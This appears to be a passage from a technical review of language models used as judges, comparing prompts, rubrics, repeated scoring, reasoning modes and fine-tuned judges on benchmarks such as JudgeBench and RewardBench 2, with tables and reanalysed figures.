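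Models don't always follow an instruction to grade against a reference answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had compared an answer with a reference, and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference covered only one of its possible meanings. The answer addressed a more obvious meaning, and Gemini ignored the reference and accepted it. That verdict broke the instruction but was arguably sensible. With only 30 verdicts checked, the true error rate could plausibly be anything up to about 17%.

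### Criteria and rubrics

Many users have no reference answer but can describe what a good answer looks like. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) measured how much such a description helps, using 1,753 questions from five categories of RewardBench 2. Each question has one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scores each answer separately (pointwise), writing a short explanation and then giving a whole number from 1 to 10. It gets the question right only if the correct answer has the highest score, and a tie for first place counts as an error. Lail and Markham kept reasoning mode off throughout to separate its effects from those of the prompt.

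RewardBench 2's standard prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, whatever the question. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 71.7%. Lail and Markham then added one sentence tailored to each category. For mathematics, it told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. They finalized these sentences before collecting any data, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

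The extra sentence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points to 74.7%, at almost no cost. Accuracy rose by 12.0 points in mathematics, from 61.2% to 73.2%, and by 3.3 points in safety, which together account for about two thirds of the overall gain. Chance could explain the changes in factuality, focus and precise instruction following.

The same sentence had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, so a sentence that helps one model evidently needs testing again on another. Sonnet's mathematics accuracy fell from 75.3% to 68.1% with one score per answer, and from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight scores averaged. The second drop is too large to attribute to chance on 183 questions. It hardly shows in the overall results because Sonnet improved on factuality and instruction following.

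Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, tried five kinds of prompt on 37 models and also found that the best prompt depended on the model. Models with at least 32 billion parameters did best with the more complex prompts, especially one that made them reason step by step. Most smaller models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better with a short prompt or a list of criteria. The tasks were mainly to recognise harmful or otherwise unwanted text, and the best judge reached an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of items needing a flag that the judge flagged). These tasks are very different from choosing between two solutions to a hard problem, but the results are a reason not to look for one prompt that suits every model.

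Feng and colleagues had the model write one rubric for each question in SAGE, their consistency test, and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. This reduced the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts (IPI) by 16.1% and the number of changes needed to produce a consistent ranking (TOV) by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge that contradicted itself on 40% of pairs would still do so on about 34%. Rewording the judging prompt made little difference to the consistency of Qwen3-4B, the only model they tried it on.

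Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to a reduction in what they call situational preference, where a model without a fixed rubric may favour completeness in one pair and brevity in the next. This is plausible, but writing a rubric also makes the model analyse the question before it judges, which could itself explain the improvement. A fairer test would compare the fixed rubric with a new one written for each pair.

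The result is about consistency, not correctness. A rubric for the counting question might require a correct total, but it wouldn't give that total, so the judge would still have to work it out.

### Averaging repeated scores

A model that samples its output can score the same answer 8 on one call and 9 on the next. Lail and Markham had their judges score each answer up to eight times and averaged the scores. The table shows the accuracy of three models from one family with the standard prompt. The last column gives the cost of eight scores per answer as a multiple of the cost of one GPT-5.4 score.

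| Model | 1 score | 2 scores | 3 scores | 5 scores | 8 scores | Cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight scores from GPT-5.4 cost only five times as much as one, because OpenAI charges for the input once when a user requests several outputs together. Two scores give more than half of the 9.8-point gain from eight. The smaller models gain more, 14.4 points for mini and 19.1 for nano. With eight scores and the extra sentence, mini reaches 81.5%, the same as GPT-5.4 with eight scores, at about a quarter of the cost.

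Much of this gain comes from removing ties. Suppose the correct answer and a wrong one both get an 8 on the first call, and the other two answers score lower. The tie counts as an error. Over eight calls, the correct answer might get five 8s and three 9s, a mean of 8.375, while the wrong one gets seven 8s and one 9, a mean of 8.125, so the correct answer wins. Exact ties become rare because a mean of eight scores has 73 possible values, compared with ten for a single score.

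Lail and Markham report how often GPT-5.4's scores tied, so we can see where the gain came from. The last column of the next table is 100% minus the other two. This assumes that the reported tie rate counts ties for first place.

| GPT-5.4 | Right | Tied | Wrong answer scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| One score, with criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Eight scores | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
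| Eight scores, with criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Averaging reduced ties by 15.9 percentage points, of which 9.8 became right verdicts and 6.1 became wrong ones. The share of questions on which GPT-5.4 chose a wrong answer therefore nearly doubled. In many of the ties, the model must have slightly preferred the wrong answer, but the scale was too coarse to show it.

A user could also break ties at random, for free. If c is the chance that a random choice among the tied answers picks the correct one, the advantage of eight scores over one shrinks to

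9.8 − 15.9c points.

If every tie is between the correct answer and one other, c is ½ and the advantage is 1.9 points. If all four answers tie every time, c is ¼ and the advantage is 5.8 points. The advantage would be larger if many ties left out the correct answer. A reasonable guess is that two to six points of the gain reflect better judgment and the rest comes from counting ties as errors. The same applies to the added criterion at one score per answer, since it reduced ties by 3.0 points and did not change the share of clear errors.

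Lail and Markham interpret the result similarly, as "noise control, not new judgment". Averaging should therefore help less where ties are impossible. A Vanilla judge on JudgeBench has to name a winner on every call, so there is no reason to expect a ten-point gain there.

Claude Haiku 4.5, with the criterion and eight scores, had the highest accuracy in the study, 85.8%, at 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score. (The results table lists 1,763 questions for this entry, although the test has only 1,753.) Lail and Markham describe this as 13.5 points above the baseline, but the baseline is a different model, Sonnet 4.6, which scored 72.3% with a single score per answer. Haiku scored 84.8% without the criterion, so the criterion added one point, which is within the margin of error. The tables give no single-score result for Haiku, and it may simply be a good judge on these questions.

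Showing the judge an example answer with its score raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by one or two points when it gave a single score, but made no difference when eight scores were averaged. Combining the example, the criterion and repeated scores from two models gave 82.6% accuracy at 6.8 times the baseline cost, while the criterion and eight GPT-5.4 scores alone gave 83.6% at 5.3 times.

Repeated judging also seems to help only if the attempts are independent. Biskupski and Kleber gave six models their own earlier verdicts and told them to correct any errors. Nearly every combination of model and prompt performed worse after this. The smallest models lost the most, while GPT-4o lost only about 0.01 in F1.

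### What a prompt cannot supply

As the number of samples grows, the mean score approaches the judge's expected score for an answer. If the judge scores the wrong answer higher on average, more samples make the wrong verdict more likely. Reference answers written by the judge have a similar limit, because the judge must be able to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared how often four models solved JudgeBench's problems with how often the same models judged the pairs correctly using the Arena-Hard prompt.

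| Model | Solved, all | Judged, all | Solved, coding | Judged, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57% | 64.29% | 88.10% | 64.29% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.71% | 56.86% | 66.67% | 50.00% |
| GPT-4o | 54.57% | 56.57% | 73.81% | 59.52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29% | 47.14% | 64.29% | 26.19% |

The four models rank in the same order on both tasks. This is weak evidence, because four is a small sample and a stronger model could be better at both tasks for unrelated reasons. *Do Before You Judge* gives more direct evidence, showing that the same judge does better or worse depending on whether it could answer the particular question.

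Being able to solve a coding problem isn't always enough to judge solutions to it. All four models wrote a working program much more often than they picked the working one from a pair. Strict scoring exaggerates the gap, since a judge that guesses on every call gets only 25% to 33%, but it can't account for all of Claude's 24-point gap. A likely reason for the gap is that a reference answer helps less with code. Two correct solutions to the counting question both end in 47, but two correct programs may share almost no lines, so the judge still has to work out what each one does.

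## The underlying model and reasoning before the verdict

Changing the underlying model affects accuracy on correctness pairs far more than changing the prompt. In the 2024 comparison, Tan and colleagues ran the Arena-Hard prompt on JudgeBench with 13 models, some of which had a reasoning mode. They ran one of these, OpenAI's o3-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The table gives six of the results under strict scoring, in per cent.

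| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.31 | 45.92 | 44.64 | 33.33 | 40.86 |
| GPT-4o | 50.65 | 54.08 | 75.00 | 59.52 | 56.57 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.99 | 69.39 | 83.93 | 83.33 | 70.57 |
| o1-preview | 66.23 | 79.59 | 85.71 | 85.71 | 75.43 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.34 | 86.73 | 85.71 | 92.86 | 76.57 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.53 | 89.80 | 87.50 | 100.00 | 80.86 |

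The top and bottom rows are 40 points apart. By comparison, switching GPT-4o from the Vanilla prompt to Arena-Hard added 6 points, and the best prompted judge, fine-tuned judge and reward model in 2024 were within 8 points of one another. Only ChatEval, at 34%, scored much lower.

Strict scoring exaggerates the gaps between models. If the judges guess at random on the pairs they can't tell apart, half credit would shrink the 40-point gap to about 27 points. That is still far larger than the two-point gap between the best fine-tuned judge and the best reward model under the same rule.

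Part of GPT-4o's 24-point deficit to o3-mini at high effort comes from judging its own answers. If this lowers GPT-4o's score as much as it seems to have lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (11 to 14 points), it explains about half of the deficit. The three o3-mini rows avoid this problem because they use the same model and prompt with different amounts of reasoning. At high effort, o3-mini judged 36 more pairs correctly than at low effort, which is too many to attribute to chance. Twenty of them were in the reasoning category, which includes logic puzzles, 7 each were in knowledge and coding, and 2 were in maths. Medium effort was enough for 17 of the 20 reasoning pairs.

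### Reasoning on and off in 2026

In the November 2026 rerun, Subramanian tested GPT-5.6 with reasoning off and with reasoning on at medium effort, using the same prompt. The rerun also included a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, in both modes, and Claude Opus 5.5 only with reasoning on. The scores below are percentages. LLMBar tests instruction following, and the RewardBench 2 questions require the judge to pick the best of four answers.

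| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, reasoning off | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning on | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning on | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning off | 65.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning on | 84.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 |

All the scores are order-averaged except those in the last row, which come from a single order.

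Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's JudgeBench score by 8.7 points, or about 30 pairs. Under strict scoring the gain would be about 13 points, because reasoning also removed most of the contradictory verdicts.

The prompt allows only a verdict and a probability as output, so with reasoning off, GPT-5.6 couldn't write out its reasoning first. An Arena-Hard judge can, and letting GPT-5.6 do the same might have recovered some of the 8.7 points without a reasoning mode. Subramanian didn't test this.

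Newer models have also improved without reasoning. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar format, a verdict with probabilities and no explanation, and showed each pair in one order. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, scored 71.7% on JudgeBench there. GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4% in Subramanian's test, both on single calls and with the orders averaged. These figures suggest that OpenAI's newer model gained about 13 points without reasoning and another 9 with it. The split is approximate because the two studies worded their prompts differently.

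The improvement is most visible in coding, where GPT-4o got 25 of the 42 pairs right in 2024 under strict scoring. GPT-5.6 without reasoning got about 40 right (96%) under order-averaged scoring. Its lowest score was 77% in the reasoning category, where Opus 5.5 with reasoning got 96%.

How much the choice of model matters depends on the test. Li and colleagues compared 15 judges, including a decision model. Their JudgeBench scores ranged from 64.0% for GPT-4.1 mini to 93.1% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which they ran at low reasoning effort. On the original RewardBench, an older test that mixes chat, safety and reasoning questions, the same judges all scored between 87.5% and 94.3%. GPT-4.1 trailed GPT-6 by 1.6 points on RewardBench and by 21.4 on JudgeBench. A developer who saw only the RewardBench scores might reasonably choose the cheaper model.

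### A small model that reasons

Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, scored almost the same on JudgeBench with reasoning on as GPT-5.6 did with reasoning off. Subramanian ran it to find out whether a small decision model did badly on correctness pairs because of its size or because it couldn't reason. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B, which is the same size as the decision model, from 65.6% to 84.0%, so the lack of reasoning seems to be the main cause.

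Qwen's score without reasoning averages both answer orders, while its score with reasoning comes from only one, so a preference for the first or second answer could have raised or lowered the score with reasoning. Without reasoning, a single call scored 62.9% on average, which makes the like-for-like gain about 21 points. Qwen without reasoning changed its verdict on 43.1% of the pairs when the answers were swapped, but its consistency with reasoning is unknown because only one order was tested.

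The model had a limit of 4,000 tokens. If it reached the limit without a verdict, the program ended its reasoning and made it answer immediately. This happened on 63% of the JudgeBench pairs. The forced verdicts were nearly as accurate as the others (82.8% against 86.0%), so unfinished reasoning was usually enough. On LLMBar the program forced only 26% of the verdicts, but these were 70.9% accurate, compared with 89.6% for the rest. A higher limit might have helped there, although the questions that used all 4,000 tokens were probably also harder.

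The small model took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, mostly because it ran on a laptop's graphics processor that was also running other jobs. GPT-5.6 with reasoning took a median of 2.7 seconds over the network. The result suggests that a small model can judge hard pairs, but gives less support for running one this way in practice.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning can make up for a model's smaller size. Qwen3.5-27B, which is from the same family and has nearly seven times as many parameters, scored 77.4% when run without reasoning and in one order.

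### What scores near 95% leave to measure

On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 94.7%, getting about 19 wrong, and GPT-5.6 scores 93.1%, getting about 24 wrong. If the two judges disagree on 20 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 2.5 points. The observed difference is only 1.6 points, so JudgeBench can't show which judge is better.

The test would also have trouble detecting further progress. Suppose a new judge corrects 8 of Opus's 19 errors and makes 3 new ones. It would make about a quarter fewer errors, but its lead of 5 pairs would fall within the 6.5-pair margin for 11 disagreements. The test could still distinguish a perfect judge from Opus.

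Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. Li and colleagues had one team member check every JudgeBench pair on which GPT-6 or the decision model JEV disagreed with the key. The checker saw neither the key nor the judges' verdicts. On the 69 pairs where GPT-6 and JEV disagreed with each other, the checker agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on 1, and reached no decision on the other 11.

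In the published scores, GPT-6 got 326 of the 350 pairs right and JEV got 275, a difference of 51, so by the answer key GPT-6 must be right on 60 of the same 69 pairs and JEV on 9. The checker favoured JEV only once, so for at least 8 of GPT-6's 24 recorded errors, the checker either preferred GPT-6's choice or couldn't decide. One person's opinion on difficult exam and programming questions isn't conclusive, and these 8 labels may be correct. Still, the highest score a judge can reach on JudgeBench without matching wrong labels could be a few points below 100%, in which case the best judges are already close to it.

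JudgeBench has been public since October 2024, and its questions come from public collections. Newer models may have seen some of these questions in training, which would raise their scores without making them better judges of new questions.

The test is still useful for weaker judges. In Li and colleagues' comparison, eight of the 14 text-writing judges scored below 80%, and differences of ten points are common among them. For stronger judges, someone could apply Tan and colleagues' method again with a newer model writing the answers.

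### Checking and solving

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. Anyone can test whether x = 3 solves an equation by substituting it, even without knowing how to solve the equation. The advantage is less clear for the question about whole numbers divisible by 3 or 5, where the obvious way to check whether 47 is correct is to count again.

Tan and colleagues tested four models as both solvers and judges. The models had similar overall scores on the two tasks, but the results differed by category. Each cell below gives the number of problems solved, then the number of pairs judged correctly with the Arena-Hard prompt.

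| Model | Knowledge (of 154) | Reasoning (of 98) | Maths (of 56) | Coding (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 / 78 | 52 / 53 | 33 / 42 | 31 / 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 / 96 | 61 / 65 | 34 / 37 | 37 / 27 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 74 / 86 | 62 / 53 | 38 / 39 | 28 / 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 / 76 | 42 / 42 | 21 / 36 | 27 / 11 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages, with two of Llama's swapped. The paper lists Llama as solving 67.86% of the 98 reasoning problems and 63.27% of the 56 maths problems, but no whole number of problems gives either percentage. Swapping them gives 62 reasoning problems and 38 maths problems solved, and the total then matches the published one.

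Tan and colleagues conclude that errors are easier to identify in maths than in code, because judges did much better than solvers in maths and worse in coding. However, GPT-4o and Gemini account for 24 of the 28 extra maths pairs the judges got right, and with the correction Llama is ahead by only one pair as a judge.

A judge can also earn points by guessing, so equal scores don't mean that the two tasks are equally easy. Consider a judge with no special ability to check answers. It solves the problem itself, picks the matching answer if its solution is correct, and otherwise flips a coin on each call. If it solves s of n problems, its expected strict score is

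s + (n − s)/4.

For GPT-4o this gives 191 + 159/4, or about 231 pairs, but the model judged only 198 correctly. The other three models also fall short, Claude by 32 pairs, Llama by 40 and Gemini by 28. Even in maths, the formula gives 150.5 pairs for the four models together, and they judged 154 correctly. Guessing alone would therefore produce most of the apparent advantage of judging in maths.

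The formula sets the hypothetical judge's score somewhat too high. Real judges often favour one position, which earns nothing under strict scoring, and a judge whose own solution is wrong may find that it matches the wrong answer and pick that answer in both orders. The solvers' totals also include some lucky guesses. The figures show that seeing two candidate answers helped these models little beyond what they could already solve, but for these reasons they don't prove that judging is harder than solving.

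A 2026 experiment by Subramanian supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 solved each JudgeBench problem with reasoning on, without seeing the two answers. Subramanian then gave its short solution to 14 decision models, which only had to determine whether each answer agreed with it. Eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 when it judged the pairs itself with reasoning. On this test, almost everything a reasoning judge contributes comes from solving the problem.

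Checking an answer seems easier when the mistake is visible in the text. Li and colleagues found that JEV, which can't reason before its verdict, matched GPT-6 on RewardBench pairs in which one program contains an obvious bug; both scored 99–100%. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, where a judge has to trace what each program does, JEV scored 21.4 points lower than GPT-6.

### When longer reasoning adds little

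If reasoning helps by solving the problem, it should help less on questions that don't require solving one. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The gains were largest in maths and coding. They were small for safety and knowledge questions, and in some cases reasoning lowered accuracy. The larger models had less to gain because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

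Zhang and colleagues read individual cases to find out why. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, and made little difference when the better answer was obvious. In some cases where reasoning hurt, the judge had broadened the question and considered irrelevant factors. These models learned to reason by solving problems rather than judging comparisons. Some developers now use reinforcement learning to train judges to reason about the comparison itself.

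Reasoning also doesn't seem to make a judge agree more with human ratings. When Subramanian had GPT-5.6 score 300 answers that people had rated for helpfulness, its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.431 without reasoning and 0.432 with it. But reasoning did help GPT-5.6 pick a correct answer from 16 candidates. On 180 maths and exam questions with a single right answer, it raised the success rate from 74.4% to 91.2%.

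A judge that already reasons may gain nothing from reasoning longer. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 gradings of written proofs. The model used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and about 10,400 at the high setting, but it agreed with the correct pass-or-fail grades 84.0% of the time at both. Ten decisions changed, but the changes cancelled out, and the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. On another sample, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. The results probably differed because Gemini's default already included as much reasoning as it could use, while GPT-OSS started with almost none.

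Scores for judges of long videos also level off as reasoning effort increases. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 51.7% at the minimal setting, 59.2% at low effort and 59.7% at high effort, although high effort used nearly twice as many output tokens as low. The study attributes the remaining errors mainly to the difficulty of finding the relevant moment in a long recording, and more reasoning about the wrong part of a video can't fix that.

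Extra reasoning can also help less than a better procedure. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether judges notice when a clinical note leaves something out. On 151 pairs of notes, a judge with an unchanged prompt scored 0.570 without reasoning and 0.670 with high reasoning effort. The single judge scored only 0.699 when it had both a list of the facts and a high reasoning budget, while a pipeline that checked each fact in a separate call scored 0.786. Both used lists of nearly 40 facts, so the pipeline's advantage seems to come from checking them one at a time.

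*SLMJury* found that when small judges were given the correct solution to a maths problem, verdicts of at most ten tokens often matched or beat long reasoning, presumably because the solution left little to work out.

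## Judges trained to write a verdict

Developers can train a general-purpose model to judge by having it imitate recorded verdicts, or by reinforcement learning, in which it reasons freely and is rewarded when its verdict is correct. The fine-tuned judges of 2024 learned by imitation. Many judges since 2025 were trained with reinforcement learning, often after a first stage of imitation.

### Imitating recorded verdicts

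Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, describe how developers put judging examples into a fixed prompt template and train the model to reproduce the recorded verdicts. The table shows the training material for five such judges.

| Judge | Base model | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA-7B | 52,000 Alpaca instructions, answers from five models |
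| JudgeLM | Vicuna | Alpaca-GPT4 and Dolly instructions, answers from 11 models |
| Auto-J | Llama-2-13B-chat | public preference data, including Chatbot Arena |
| Prometheus 2 | Mistral-7B or Mixtral-8x7B | synthetic examples, many of them from GPT-4 |
| Skywork critics | Llama-3.1 8B or 70B | public and proprietary judging data |

JudgeLM was trained on verdicts from GPT-4. Sources conflict on where the training verdicts for PandaLM and Auto-J came from. Huang and colleagues attribute PandaLM's to GPT-3.5 and Auto-J's to people, while Tan and colleagues attribute PandaLM's to crowdworkers and Auto-J's to GPT-4. The developers of Prometheus 2 trained one copy of the model to grade single answers and another to compare pairs, then merged the two copies' parameters.

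A training example in JudgeLM's format could use the earlier question about counting multiples of 3 or 5. The prompt s contains the question and both answers. The recorded output y might be "9 4", followed by an explanation that the second answer rounds 100/15 up and subtracts 7 instead of 6. Training minimises

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which makes each token of the record more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. JudgeLM writes its scores first, so it has to choose them before it has written any reasoning. If GPT-4 gave the higher score to the wrong answer, training would teach that mistake just as readily.

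### Rewarding correct verdicts

Training a judge with reinforcement learning requires only a label showing which of two answers is better. The model writes several judgments of the same pair, a program extracts the verdicts, and each judgment gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model judges the counting pair eight times and is right five times. The rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so GRPO gives each correct judgment an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Training then makes everything in the five correct judgments more probable, including any bad reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict. If all eight were correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair. *RightDiff* therefore uses only pairs that the model judged correctly two to six times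 out of eight.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its training data on those of RM-R1, an earlier judge of this kind. It uses part of an 80,000-pair preference collection from Skywork, 8,000 pairs of programs and 10,000 pairs on mathematics, and adds human preferences from HelpSteer3. Each program pair consists of a working program and a copy with a deliberate bug, and each mathematics pair consists of a correct solution step and a wrong one. Much of this material therefore resembles correctness pairs. Tan and colleagues had argued that the data behind earlier judges contained too few hard examples to improve the judges' reasoning.

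### Why most of the 2024 judges scored below 50%

Tan and colleagues give three reasons for the low JudgeBench scores: truncated answers, tied or unreadable verdicts, and contradictions between the verdicts for the two answer orders. The table breaks down each fine-tuned judge's 700 calls. The last column gives the estimated strict score of a judge that ignored the answers and picked verdicts at random with the same frequencies.

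| Judge | First / second answer | Tie | Unreadable | Contradictory pairs | Score | Score if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 45 / 114 | 479 | 62 | 29.1% | 13.1% | 17–19% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 399 / 229 | 72 | 0 | 59.7% | 25.1% | 28% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 355 / 312 | 33 | 0 | 54.6% | 26.9% | 27% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 344 / 264 | 92 | 0 | 38.0% | 35.7% | 30% |
| Auto-J | 289 / 378 | 33 | 0 | 43.7% | 36.6% | 27% |
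| Prometheus 2, 7B | 395 / 232 | 0 | 73 | 52.3% | 34.9% | 19–28% |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 331 / 328 | 0 | 41 | 40.0% | 40.3% | 22–28% |
| Prometheus 2 BGB, 8x7B | 239 / 215 | 0 | 246 | 43.7% | 39.4% | 10–33% |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 346 / 354 | 0 | 0 | 18.9% | 53.4% | 25% |
| Skywork critic, 70B | 390 / 310 | 0 | 0 | 18.3% | 57.4% | 25% |

JudgeLM-7B, for example, picked the first answer on 57% of calls, the second on 33%, and neither on 10%. A judge choosing at random with those frequencies would get both verdicts right on 19% of pairs, and one right verdict plus a tie on another 9%. Where the last column gives a range, unreadable verdicts earn nothing in the lower figure and count as ties in the higher one.

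The judges that scored below 50% did so for two different reasons. PandaLM and the two smaller JudgeLM models did no better than judges that ignored the answers. Auto-J and Prometheus 2 showed some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but lost many points under strict scoring because they contradicted themselves so often.

The three judges at chance level all have a 2,048-token limit. JudgeBench answers average about 560 tokens each, so two of them can take up more than half the limit before the question and instructions are added. Tan and colleagues removed the beginning of long answers because the final result usually comes at the end, and cutting the end had worked worse in early trials. But this can remove the mistake, so on the counting question a judge might see only that one answer concludes with 47 and the other with 46. JudgeLM-33B has the same limit and did somewhat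 better, so truncation can't be the whole explanation.

PandaLM's main problem was ties, which made up 479 of its 700 verdicts. The BGB version of Prometheus 2, which was trained further on another set of evaluation tasks, often gave verdicts that the program couldn't read, such as "10/10", "3" or "Neither A nor B". The paper's table lists 246 of these, but its text gives 215, which is the number of times this judge picked the second answer.

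The base models were also weak. Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained as a judge, scored 40.9% with the Arena-Hard prompt, higher than any of the eight judges listed above the Skywork critics in the table.

### The same model before and after training

The next table compares the Skywork critics with their base models. It gives the number of pairs each judged correctly under strict scoring, calculated from Tan and colleagues' percentages.

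| Judge | Knowledge (of 154) | Reasoning (of 98) | Maths (of 56) | Coding (of 42) | All (of 350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 45 | 25 | 14 | 143 |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 79 | 53 | 41 | 14 | 187 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79 | 48 | 34 | 22 | 183 |
| Skywork critic, 70B | 86 | 54 | 41 | 20 | 201 |

The 8B critic gained 12.57 points (44 pairs) over its base model, and the 70B critic gained 5.14 points (18 pairs) over its own. The 8B critic's gain is too large to be chance. The 70B critic's gain exceeds the 95% margin only if its results differed from its base model's on at most 84 pairs. Neither critic improved in coding.

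The critics and their base models also had different prompts, and part of the gain may come from greater consistency rather than better discrimination. With half credit for pairs on which it contradicts itself, the 8B critic scores 62.9%. The paper doesn't report how often the Llama models contradicted themselves, but if Llama-3.1-8B guessed at random on every pair it couldn't tell apart, its half-credit score would be about 61%. The 12.57-point gain would then shrink to about 2 points, and under the same assumption the 70B critic would score slightly below its base model. This estimate is rough, but it means the JudgeBench scores don't establish that the critics are much better at recognising the correct answer.

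The gain for Prometheus 2 is larger but is weaker evidence of better judgment. Its 7B version scored 34.86%, while its base model, Mistral-7B, scored about 7% with either the Vanilla or the Arena-Hard prompt. (The paper's table for this comparison lists 38.31% for Prometheus 2, which is its score on knowledge questions alone.) Mistral nearly always picked the first answer or declared a tie, so any training that stopped this would have raised its score considerably.

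Feng and colleagues compared six trained judges with their base models on SAGE-Hard, their consistency test. Each figure is the share of pairs that received contradictory verdicts (IPI), so lower is better.

| Base model | Before training | Judge | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.687 | M-Prometheus-3B | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.687 | JudgeLRM-3B | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.815 | M-Prometheus-7B | 0.528 |
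| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.815 | JudgeLRM-7B | 0.643 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.765 | Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.592 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.573 | Skywork critic, 8B | 0.440 |

Five of the six became more consistent, which supports the idea that consistency accounts for part of the gains on JudgeBench. But their consistency was very low to begin with, and even after training, four of the six contradicted themselves more often than they would have by choosing at random (0.5).

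JudgeLRM-3B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, got worse. Its contradictions rose from 0.758 to 0.909 on factual questions and from 0.795 to 0.930 in the focus category, while mathematics hardly changed. The 7B version improved in every category, with contradictions falling most in safety (from 0.840 to 0.502) and mathematics (from 0.712 to 0.404). Feng and colleagues suggest that the smaller model learned biases in the training data that the larger one could overcome by reasoning, but with only two sizes to compare, this is a guess.

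### Is a fine-tuned judge only a classifier?

Huang and colleagues tested PandaLM-7B, JudgeLM-7B, Auto-J and the first version of Prometheus, and argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for its training task. On this view, the judge no longer follows new instructions but sorts answers by whatever features predicted the verdicts in its training data, so it does well only on similar data.

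Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on tasks that differed from their training. Prometheus had learned to grade one answer at a time. When asked to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test set, it was right 24.6% of the time, but this rose to 54.2% when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the grades. On MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations, the four judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

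The judges also responded poorly to new prompts. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual format when told to explain before giving a verdict. Auto-J scored 58.3% on a test of factual accuracy when told to judge factual accuracy, and 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test set from 68.2% to 41.1%. The examples also cut GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 64.9%, so JudgeLM's drop is weaker evidence than it seems.

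On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks more appealing, the four judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. These results fit the idea that the judges had learned to reward length and fluency.

The most direct test was to train classifiers. For each of the four judges' training sets, Huang and colleagues trained one copy of Vicuna-7B to write its verdict and another to output it through an added classification layer. They also trained DeBERTa, an older type of language model about 20 times smaller. On JudgeLM's test set, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, respectively. Their verdicts were also much more similar to one another than to GPT-4's, with F1 scores of 83 to 85 between any two of them and about 65 with GPT-4.

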